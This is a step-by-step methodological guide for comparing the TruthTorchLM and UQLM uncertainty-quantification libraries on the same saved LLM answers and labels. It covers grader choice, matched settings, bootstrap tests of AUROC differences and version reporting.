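TruthTorchLM's evaluation function and UQLM's `generate_and_score` each generate their own answers. If both are run separately, the difference in AUROC would reflect differences in the answers and labels as well as the methods. The following procedure separates these effects.

1. **Generate the answers once and save them.** The file should contain each prompt, the original response, the samples and, for grey-box methods, the log-probabilities with as many alternatives as the provider returns. UQLM's `use_best` option has to be off so that the original response stays in place.

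2. **Label the original responses once.** The grader should be a model that neither wrote the answers nor plays a part in the method. Checking a random 100 labels by hand gives a rough error rate (if it is 5%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points). Reading the answers on which the grader and a string comparison disagree is a quick way to find systematic errors.

3. **Score the saved answers in each library.** UQLM's `score` method accepts them directly. In TruthTorchLM, the user can call a method's `forward` function on an existing answer, but should check in the installed code whether it accepts saved samples or draws new ones.

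4. **Begin with settings that match as closely as possible, then change one at a time.** For semantic entropy, that means the same NLI model, the same weighting of the groups and the same decision about including the original response. If the scores still differ after a change of sign and scale, the answers with the largest differences usually reveal the cause.

5. **Test whether the difference is larger than chance.** Draw the questions again at random with replacement, say 1,000 times, and calculate both AUROC values each time. Because both methods score the same answers, the difference between them often varies less than either value alone. If it changes sign in many of the draws, the data don't support a ranking.

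6. **Repeat the comparison with a second judge and with answer length as a baseline.** A lead that disappears under another judge may come from the labels. Any calibration should use separate questions.

7. **Report the versions and settings with the result.** These include the package version, the exact names of the answering model, the NLI model and the judge, the judge's prompt, any label threshold, the number of samples and their temperature. For UQLM ensembles tuned with the default grader, it is also worth stating whether the tuning took place before or after version 0.4.0.
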